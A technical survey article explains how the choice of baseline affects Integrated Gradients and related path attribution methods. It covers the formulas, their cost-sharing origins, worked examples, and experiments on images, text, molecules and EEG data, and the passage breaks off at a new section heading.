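# The choice of baseline in Integrated Gradients and other path attribution methods

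## How path attribution works and where the baseline enters

Path attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the input's features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a patient's record. Each feature's share is called its attribution and can be positive or negative. To calculate the attributions, a method starts from a second input, called the baseline, moves gradually to the input being explained, and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each feature along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, the best-known of these methods.

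The baseline represents missing information. People assign blame by a similar comparison. Someone who says a wet road caused a crash is comparing the crash with what would have happened on a dry road. The comparison is harder to set up for a model because every input feature must have a value. An image classifier cannot accept a photograph with a pixel missing, and any value put in that pixel's place is itself a colour. Researchers have tried black images, blurred copies of the input, inputs for which the model's prediction is neutral, averages over real data, and baselines chosen to suit a particular question. These choices can produce very different explanations of the same prediction, and researchers still disagree about which to use.

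### Features, scores and attributions

Here, a model is a function $F$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number. Each entry $x_i$ is a feature. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which are the brightnesses of its pixels.

A classifier returns one number for each class, so we have to choose which one to explain. The chosen number is the class score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use one of the model's output probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the raw score that the model computes before converting scores into probabilities.

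An attribution method takes the input being explained, $x$, and a baseline, $x'$, and returns one signed number per feature. A positive number means the feature raised the score relative to the baseline, and a negative number means it lowered the score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edge of a lesion and negative inside it, so the researchers concluded that the network was relying on the boundary. A retina specialist could use a finding like this to decide how far to trust the grade.

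### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The score of a linear model is easy to divide among its features. If $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, then feature $i$ adds $w_ix_i$ to the score, and practitioners routinely inspect these products when they debug such models. The products have an implicit baseline of zero, because $w_ix_i$ is the change in the score when $x_i$ goes from zero to its present value.

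A deep network has no fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is its gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ moves slightly and every other feature stays the same. Neural network software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, so an obvious first attempt at attribution is to multiply each partial derivative at the input by the value of its feature.

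That attempt fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-variable network, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the score rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ must account for the whole difference because it is the only variable. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so any method that multiplies by it gives $x$ an attribution of zero.

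When a classifier is already confident, a small change to any one pixel may barely affect its output, even though the pixels together produce that confidence. Researchers call this saturation. In the 2017 experiments, gradients taken at the input tended to highlight irrelevant parts of the picture, which the researchers attributed to saturation.

### Adding up gradients along a path

The remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input, so that the part of the journey on which the score was still moving gets counted. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path through the space of possible inputs, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ at the baseline and $\gamma(1) = x$ at the input being explained. The attribution of feature $i$ along that path is

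$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x') = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

At each point on the path, the formula multiplies the score's sensitivity to feature $i$ by the rate at which the path changes feature $i$, and the integral adds up these products. Each choice of path $\gamma$ gives a different path attribution method.

Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, on which every feature covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time. The speed of feature $i$ is then the constant $x_i - x_i'$, which comes out in front of the integral:

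$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The factor in front is the distance from feature $i$'s baseline value to its actual value. The point inside the integral, $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. Since $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line, and the attribution is the distance times this average. In the ReLU example, the distance is 2 and the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is therefore one half, and $x$ receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the change in the function's output.

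Some methods use a path other than a straight line. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several, including Guided Integrated Gradients, which at each step moves the features with the smallest gradients, and Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. The straight line remains the standard path, and with it the user only has to choose the baseline.

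On a computer the integral becomes a sum. The user picks a number of steps $m$, and the program computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. In the ReLU example, the sum approaches the integral as the number of steps grows. One step gives 0, because the only gradient in the sum is the one at the input, which is 0. Five steps give 0.8, 21 give 0.95 and 101 give 0.99. Sarpong and Commey point out that with a baseline of zero the one-step sum is exactly gradient times input, which makes gradient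 times input a very coarse approximation of Integrated Gradients.

### Completeness

The attributions of any path method add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i^{\gamma}(x, x') = F(x) - F(x') .$$

The proof takes two steps. Write $g(\alpha) = F(\gamma(\alpha))$ for the score as it varies along the path. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of the contributions of the separate features,

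$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} .$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the right, the integral of each term in the sum is the attribution of one feature. The attributions therefore add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ for any path from $x'$ to $x$, though different paths may divide this total differently among the features.

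Completeness puts the attributions in the same units as the model's score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that an attribution's size is how much of the change in score the feature accounts for, and its sign is the direction. Completeness matters most when someone uses the score as a quantity, as an insurer would with a model that sets premiums. It also provides a check on the sum over steps. If the attributions do not roughly add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the user should increase $m$.

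When the score at the baseline, $F(x')$, is close to zero, the attributions add up to approximately the prediction itself, so they can be read as shares of it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with this property. Using such a baseline, they studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They reported that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46 per cent of one molecule's score, and all other pairs together contributed −3 per cent. These percentages depend on the baseline, which in that experiment was a molecule whose atom and bond descriptions were all zeros, even though they can look like facts about the molecule and the network alone.

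### The two places where the baseline acts

The Integrated Gradients formula uses the baseline in the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ and inside the integral, where it determines the path along which gradients accumulate. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for weather and climate models, describes an Integrated Gradients attribution as the model's sensitivity along the path, scaled by the feature's change from its baseline. Changing the baseline affects both the sensitivity and the scale.

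If a feature has the same value in the baseline as in the input, the input-minus-baseline factor is zero and so is the attribution, no matter how much the model relies on that feature. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a blackbird. With a black image as the baseline, the bird's black pixels get zero attribution, even if the model uses them to recognise the bird.

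The same thing can happen in medicine. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, worked with recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, in which low values can be the symptom because they mark places where the normal wave of muscle contraction is absent. A baseline of zeros is close to the values in those diseased regions, so the factor (input minus baseline) shrinks towards zero where a doctor would want the explanation to highlight the signal.

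The inputs along the path affect the attributions in ways that are hard to see on a finished heat map. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) observe in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the inputs between a black image and a photograph are dimmed copies of the photograph. These at least look like something a camera could produce. Other baselines can lead to less realistic inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the average state of a physical system, a common baseline in geoscience, may be one that the system never enters. Even when both endpoints are physically possible, the inputs between them may not be. Such inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, so training did little to constrain the model's output there. Their gradients count in the average just as much as the gradients at realistic inputs.

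A small change in the baseline can move the whole attribution from one feature to another by changing which gradients the straight line passes through. Let $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and let the input be $(1, 1)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Integrated Gradients is undefined for the baseline $(0, 0)$, because the two features are equal all along the line and the partial derivatives do not exist there. With baseline $(0, 0.1)$, $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$ at every point before the input, so only $x_2$ affects the score and it receives the whole change of 0.9. With baseline $(0.1, 0)$, $x_1$ receives the whole 0.9 instead. The distance each feature travels differs by only 0.1 between these two baselines.

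The factor for feature $i$ depends only on that feature's own baseline value, but the average gradient given by the integral depends on the baseline values of all the features. Changing the baseline colour in one corner of an image can therefore change the attribution of a pixel in the opposite corner, if the model combines the two.

### Where the method came from: sharing a cost

Economists had this formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In the cost-sharing problem, as Moulin and Vohra describe it, each of a finite set of agents demands some quantity of a good, and a method must divide the joint cost of these demands among the agents. Attribution has the same structure, with features in place of the agents' demands and a class score in place of the cost.

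Integrated Gradients corresponds to a solution from the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. Shapley had earlier proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among a finite number of players. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, each receives the average amount by which their arrival raises the total. Aumann and Shapley extended this idea to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. As Neyman (2001) explains in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, a player's value is then their expected marginal contribution to a perfect sample of all the players, where the sample's size is a fraction $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The result is an integral along a single path, known as the diagonal formula.

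The straight line in Integrated Gradients is that diagonal. A perfect sample of size 0.4 contains 40 per cent of every agent's demand, which is the point $\alpha = 0.4$ on the line from zero to the full demands. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) applies the idea to goods that come in whole units. It treats each unit demanded as a separate player, computes the Shapley value of each unit, and charges each agent the sum for their units. Sundararajan and Najmi apply the same construction to models by splitting each feature's change into $m$ small steps and treating the steps as players. As $m$ grows, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps converges to its Integrated Gradients attribution, provided the model is smooth.

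According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan were the first to apply the theory, in 1978, when they used it to set telephone rates that shared the cost of the service fairly among its users. In 1982 Billera and Heath, and separately Mirman and Tauman, restated it in terms of cost functions, without reference to games. In the same literature, Friedman (2004) gave a direct proof that additive cost-sharing methods, those whose shares add when cost functions are added, are sums of path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues based their case for Integrated Gradients partly on his results, though it is disputed whether such formal requirements can justify an attribution method for neural networks.

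In the telephone case, the path naturally starts at zero demand, where nobody makes any calls and there is no cost to share. Lundstrom and colleagues list the assumptions in this setting: the comparison is always with zero demand, zero demand costs nothing, and extra demand never lowers the total cost, so nobody's share is negative. None of these assumptions has to hold for a neural network. Its score at the baseline can be any number, its score may fall as a feature increases, and its attributions can be positive or negative.

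For the baseline, the most important loss is that zero no longer means absence. A pixel value of zero is black, which is a colour like any other. A blood glucose value of zero means that the patient's blood contains no glucose, not that the measurement is missing. Sometimes the meaning of zero depends on the units. Integrated Gradients gives a temperature the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit if the user converts the baseline along with everything else. But a user who enters 0 in both cases is choosing the freezing point of water in Celsius and about −18 °C in Fahrenheit.

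Cost sharing also supplied a relative of Integrated Gradients that moves in jumps. Sundararajan and Najmi call it Baseline Shapley. Let $F(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S})$ be the score when the features in a set $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{BS}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\Big[F\big(x_{S \cup \{i\}}; x'_{N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})}\big) - F\big(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S}\big)\Big] .$$

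Baseline Shapley switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the score changes when feature $i$ switches, and averages that change over all $n!$ orders. Each order traces a path along the edges of the box that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners, so Baseline Shapley is an average of path methods. It also needs a baseline, because features that have not yet been switched must have some value.

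Averaging over orders needs no gradients, so it works with decision trees, but an exact calculation takes $2^n$ evaluations of the model for $n$ features. Its results can differ from those of Integrated Gradients. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, the feature that limits the minimum, while averaging over orders gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

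### One product, four baselines

With a single feature, as in the ReLU example, completeness requires that feature to receive the whole difference in score between the input and the baseline. Two features are enough to show the baseline's full effect. For example, the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ has a score of 6 at the input $(2, 3)$. Here $x_1$ can be read as hours worked and $x_2$ as the hourly wage, so that $F$ is the pay.

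The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the gradient to average is just the value of $x_2$ along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - x_1')\int_0^1 \big(x_2' + \alpha(x_2 - x_2')\big)\,d\alpha = \frac{(x_1 - x_1')(x_2 + x_2')}{2} .$$

By the same steps, $\mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - x_2')(x_1 + x_1')/2$. The baseline value $x_1'$ affects the attribution to $x_1$ through the distance, and $x_2'$ affects it through the average gradient. The table gives each attribution as distance times average gradient.

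| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 × 1.5 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 5 |

Baseline Shapley produces the same attributions. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree whenever the model is a plain product of its features. They differ on $x_1x_2^2$. At the same input, with baseline $(0, 0)$, that model's score is 18. Integrated Gradients attributes 6 to $x_1$ and 12 to $x_2$, while Baseline Shapley attributes 9 to each.

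Each row of the table can be read as a comparison of pay. The wage gets credit for all 6 units when the baseline is the same two hours at no wage, and the hours get all the credit when the baseline is the same wage for no hours. With a baseline of no hours and no wage, the credit splits evenly, since neither earns anything without the other. With a baseline of one hour at a wage of 1, there are only 5 units of extra pay to explain, and the wage gets the larger part. Sarpong and Commey apply the same function to the input $(1, 1)$ and find that changing the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ moves the credit from an even split to $x_2$ alone. They conclude that both attributions are valid relative to their baselines, because each reflects a different comparison.

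Choosing a baseline by its score does not determine the attributions, as the first three rows show. All three baselines score exactly zero, so the attributions add up to the full prediction of 6 in each case, yet the share of $x_1$ ranges from none of it to all of it. Attributions can also fall outside that range. Every baseline of the form $(t, 0)$ scores zero and gives $x_1$ an attribution of $3 - 1.5t$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $3 + 1.5t$. At $t = 5$ these are −4.5 and 10.5. That baseline represents five hours of work for no pay, so working only two hours gets a negative attribution, and the wage gets more than the full prediction to offset it.

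## The view that a blank input stands for no information

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients and described what its baseline should be. They argue that people assign blame by imagining the cause away, so an attribution needs an input from which the possible causes are absent. They hold that most deep networks have a natural input of this kind, where the prediction is neutral. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, it is the black image, which contains no object. The attributions for a photograph of an elephant then divide the difference between its score and the black image's score among the pixels.

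This view is also easy to put into practice. Making a black image requires no training data or second model. The same image can be used for every photograph, so all of a network's attributions are relative to a single baseline.

### A near-zero score and no signal

Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a good baseline. The model's score for it should be close to zero, and it should "convey a complete absence of signal". The near-zero score lets a user read the attributions as shares of the prediction. But very different inputs can all score zero, as the pay example showed, so the choice among them has to rest on the no-signal condition.

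Sundararajan and colleagues show that a near-zero score is not enough with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to change a network's output. Suppose someone makes tiny changes to the pixels of a microscope photograph so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered photograph then meets the score condition for a baseline when explaining a photograph of an elephant. But it still shows a microscope, whose shape enters the explanation through the difference $x_i - x_i'$. In a patch of plain sky behind the elephant, that difference jumps wherever the microscope has an edge, so the heat map can show edges that the elephant photograph does not contain. Halfway along the path, the network receives an elephant and a microscope superimposed. Sundararajan and colleagues want the features that stand out in the attributions to be properties of the input alone.

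The network's score for a candidate baseline can be computed, but there is no formula for absence of signal, so in practice a person looks at the baseline and judges whether it contains anything. That judgement may be wrong, because adversarial examples show that networks respond to patterns people cannot see.

Whether a neutral prediction gives near-zero scores depends on the number of classes. A classifier that favours no class gives each a probability of 0.001 if there are 1,000 classes, but 0.5 if there are two. If a two-class classifier gives the baseline a near-zero score for one class, it is confident of the other.

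### Blank images, words and molecules

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for both of their image networks, one that recognises objects and one that grades eye disease. They note that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is the pixel's brightness, so the heat map partly reproduces the photograph. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that multiplying by the input often sharpens attribution maps, and that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image. A cleaner heat map is therefore weak evidence that black represents absence better than noise does.

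A language network replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called its embedding. Integrated Gradients gives an attribution to every number in the list, and the user usually adds these up to get one attribution per word. Sundararajan and colleagues chose embeddings made entirely of zeros as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, or short vectors, so that in the limit a word of no importance would have an embedding of zero. They concede that the all-zero embedding, unlike a black image, is not a valid input to the network, but say that it works for this mathematical reason.

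"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" tests the zero-embedding baseline on a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions identified "how many" as a sign that the answer is a number, which matches hand-written rules, and suggested "total number" as a new rule. They also showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. For a translation system, the paper uses a baseline that zeroes the embeddings of every token except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. The German output "morgen" was then attributed mostly to the English input "morning". These results make sense, but the paper does not run the same examples with another baseline, so they are not evidence that zero is better than the alternatives.

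The molecule network fits this view best. Its input describes each atom by a list with a 1 for the atom's type, such as carbon or oxygen, and a 0 for every other type. It describes bonds similarly. A 0 in such a list already means "not this type", so a list of all zeros describes an atom of no type. This is close to the telephone example from economics, where zero means the absence of demand.

### Zero as the default

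Sarpong and Commey report that many implementations of Integrated Gradients use a baseline of zeros by default, a choice they call "often pathological". The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also gives the all-zero vector as the method's default. Many users therefore adopt this view without arguing for it. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares language models with brain recordings of people listening to stories, uses the default baseline of the language-model tool in Captum, a software library for attribution. For a related method, the same study replaced every token's ID with 0. That ID refers to the first token in the vocabulary, so the baseline consisted of that token's embedding, which need not be close to zero.

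Ancona and colleagues offer a justification for zero. Each unit $j$ in a typical network computes

$$z_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji} z_i + b_j\Big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the outputs of the previous layer, the $w_{ji}$ are weights, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. If all the inputs are zero, the sum vanishes and the unit outputs $f(b_j)$. If the network also has no biases and $f(0) = 0$, every unit outputs zero, and so does every class score. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores are often near zero even in networks with biases, and they conclude that the choice of zero is "reasonable, although arbitrary".

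For some of the networks that fit this justification exactly, Integrated Gradients loses its advantage over the plain gradient. Suppose the network uses only ReLU functions and has no biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ then multiplies its raw score by the same number, so $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and cancelling $\alpha$ gives

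$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so its average equals the gradient at the input, and the attribution is $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. The 2024 review reports this equivalence with gradient times input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives a different result only when the network has biases or something else that makes the score nonlinear along the line, such as the conversion of scores into probabilities.

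### Zero, padding and mask tokens in language models

The zero embedding has worked poorly as a baseline in large language models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Jacobian Scopes* on LLaMA-3.2, using a prompt for which the model predicts that a person is "liberal". Their method, which uses the gradient at the actual input, traced this prediction to the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients instead gave disproportionate influence to the first tokens of the prompt, which obscured the influence of "Columbia".

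They then examined the gradients along the path. Near the baseline, at around $\alpha = 0.01$, the earliest tokens had almost all the influence, which fell off roughly exponentially with position. They explained this by the "attention sink", the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. The gradients were also large in this region, so it dominated the average. Further along the path, the highest values often fell on words such as "and". Liu and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients performs poorly on language models because so much of its path is out of distribution. They based this diagnosis on a single worked example and were promoting a rival method, but the mechanism they describe does not depend on the particular prompt.

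Normalisation probably adds to the problem. Models like LLaMA rescale each token's vector to a standard length at the start of every layer. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the embedding is a hundredth of its normal length, so a small change of fixed size is a hundred times larger relative to the embedding, and the model's response to it can be much steeper. The argument from small norms does not cover this case, because it concerns one unimportant word in an otherwise normal sentence, while the zero baseline shrinks every word at once.

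Other researchers use one of the model's special tokens as the blank. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token, arguing that it is a neutral signal with a consistent definition. Another option is the padding token, which is added to shorter texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Software normally makes the model ignore padding, but the model does read it when it is used as a baseline. Padding means nothing to a person, but it was not neutral for the language models tested in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025). When the models read it, even small amounts shifted their internal activations and lowered the quality of text from smaller and older models, and large amounts could get past safety guardrails.

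The mask token seems the most promising candidate, because models such as RoBERTa learn language by guessing the words that masks hide. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared it with zeros, padding and the average of all RoBERTa's word embeddings. They used a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals, and ran Integrated Gradients with 300 steps on 4,735 tweets and sentences from four collections. To score each baseline, they removed the words with the largest attributions and measured how much the rating changed, then kept only those words and measured again.

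The choice of baseline made little difference overall, but mask tokens did worst, by a statistically significant margin. The other three did about equally well, and Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero from among them because the model's rating for it was usually closest to zero.

The poor result for masks may come from RoBERTa's training, which hides only a minority of the words in a passage. A text made entirely of masks is therefore unfamiliar to it. Some diffusion language models generate text by starting from a sequence of masks and filling it in, so such a text is familiar to them. Models that write one token after another, as most chatbots do, usually have no mask token. Whether a language model has a natural blank input may therefore depend on its training.

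### A feature at its baseline value gets no credit

The main objection to blank baselines comes from the factor $x_i - x_i'$, which is zero for any feature at its baseline value. A feature close to its baseline value gets very little credit. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the baseline is black, the factor is 0.02 for a pixel at 0.02 and 1 for a white pixel.

The blackbird example showed this problem with a black baseline, but it arises with any constant colour. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) demonstrated it on Inception V4, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. When they used another colour as the baseline, the method did not highlight pixels of that colour, even where they belonged to the main object. In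 *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion and colleagues (2019) made the general point that a user who chooses a constant baseline makes that value unimportant by definition.

In medicine, the feature that receives no attribution can be the symptom itself, as in the oesophagus recordings. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses random noise instead of a black baseline for photographs of skin lesions, because black is strongly associated with melanoma, the cancer that the network is meant to detect.

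A model with two pixels shows how completely the credit can move. Let

$$F(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)\,x_2 ,$$

which is largest when the first pixel is black and the second is white. It is a crude detector for a dark animal against a bright background. The input $(0, 1)$ gets the maximum score of 1. With the black baseline $(0, 0)$, only $x_2$ changes along the path, so the background gets all the credit and the animal gets none. With the white baseline $(1, 1)$, only $x_1$ changes, and the animal gets all the credit. Both baselines score exactly zero and both look blank, so neither of the conditions from 2017 gives a reason to prefer one to the other.

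Outside images, the baseline value can also be meaningful. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe a model trained on health records that has learned, correctly, that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the predicted risk is explained with a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

The same baseline would also distort the explanations of healthy patients. For someone with normal blood sugar, the path starts at a fatal level and the predicted risk falls as blood sugar rises, so an ordinary reading could get a large negative attribution, as if it were protecting the patient. This baseline fails both of the 2017 conditions, since its predicted risk is high and zero blood sugar is a strong signal. The example is therefore an objection to using zeros out of habit, because someone who applied the conditions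 would look for a reading that the model treats as harmless.

Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline value is ambiguous because it must be a valid input to the network. The same number can stand for a missing feature or be the feature's actual value in a real input, and the attribution method cannot distinguish the two.

### Two replies to the objection

One reply is that a method is right to give no attribution to pixels that match the baseline. If black stands for "missing", then a black pixel is a missing pixel, and a method should not report missing features as important. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this and describe it as central to the definition of a baseline. Moreover, attributions explain the difference between the input and the baseline, and a pixel that is the same in both cannot account for any of it.

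This defence is good where the baseline value records absence, as a zero does in the description of a molecule. It is weaker for photographs, because it assumes that a black pixel is a missing pixel, which is the point in dispute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very likely help the network recognise it. A user cannot learn from a black baseline whether the network relied on the camera's body.

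The other reply is to use more than one blank. The 2024 review lists a combined black and white baseline among the alternatives to plain black. A user can run Integrated Gradients once from each colour and average the attributions. No pixel is both black and white, so its difference from at least one of the two baselines is always nonzero. In the two-pixel example, the average sensibly gives half the credit to the animal and half to the background.

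Averaging does not remove the blindness in every model, though. In a linear model, feature $i$ gets $w_i x_i$ from a black baseline and $w_i(x_i - 1)$ from a white one. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[w_i x_i + w_i(x_i - 1)\big] = w_i\big(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

which is exactly the attribution from a mid-grey baseline. A mid-grey pixel now gets zero, because its positive and negative attributions cancel. In a nonlinear network the average gradients on the two paths usually differ, so the cancellation is only partial, but pixels near the middle of the range remain at a disadvantage. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee also ask which colours a user should average over, and why. Black and white are the ends of the brightness scale, which is a reason of sorts, but it has little to do with absence of information.

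Noise baselines have the same problem at scattered pixels. If each baseline pixel takes a random brightness between 0 and 1, about one pixel in ten will by chance land within 0.05 of its value in the photograph and lose nearly all its credit. Averaging over many noise images removes this effect. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that the averaged maps look less noisy and more sensitive, but still leave much room for improvement. In a linear model, averaging over uniform noise gives the same result as a mid-grey baseline, because the average brightness of the noise is one half. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee also try baselines computed from the photograph itself, such as a blurred copy or the valid image farthest from it in pixel values, but these are no longer blank inputs.

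### Experiments with zero and noise

Tests on image networks have not settled which blank is best, but the choice can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* evaluated Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs with a test that gives higher scores for ranking the influential pixels first. The method scored 0.156 with a zero image and 0.272 with an image filled with the average colour.

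*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines and found much smaller differences among constants. On the image model EVA-02, five constant baselines, including all zeros and all ones, scored between 0.587 and 0.591 on one measure where higher is better, and uniform noise scored 0.618. On a deletion test, where lower is better, noise scored 0.549 and zeros scored 0.537. The study concludes that the effect of the baseline depends on the model and follows no general pattern.

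Šarčević and Frid (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They used electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, from 140 adults, half of them diagnosed with major depression. They cut the first five minutes of each person's 19-channel recording into two-second pieces and trained a network to recognise depression. Average accuracy was 91 per cent in five-fold cross-validation, in which each person's recordings serve as test data for one of five separately trained networks.

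They ran Integrated Gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified pieces. One baseline was a signal of zeros, which they took to represent complete absence of signal. The other was random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data but without a recording's patterns over time. They ranked the 19 channels by absolute attribution, averaged over time and people, and compared the rankings from the two baselines.

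They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They plot the values for each fold and describe them as "consistently high". The sets of top-ranked channels also varied little. It is somewhat unclear what they compared, because in the methods section they describe the second baseline as noise based on the training data, but in the results section they refer to "subject-specific local baselines".

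The design made agreement likely. Šarčević and Frid had rescaled each channel to average zero in the training data, so the noise was centred on the zero baseline. In a linear model, averaging over such noise would give exactly the zero-baseline attributions. Taking absolute values and averaging over thousands of pieces also hides most of what a baseline can change in a single explanation. For instance, an EEG signal crosses zero many times a second, and with a zero baseline every sample at a crossing gets no credit, even in the middle of an important wave. A ranking of whole channels cannot show this. The researchers did look at attributions over time, but found them too unstable to interpret.

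The study also included DeepSHAP, a related method, with 40 randomly chosen pieces of real recordings as its baselines. Its channel rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with those of the other methods, compared with 0.93 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method. DeepSHAP also calculates its attributions differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement came from using real recordings instead of a blank.

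## The view that absence is the same input with its detail removed

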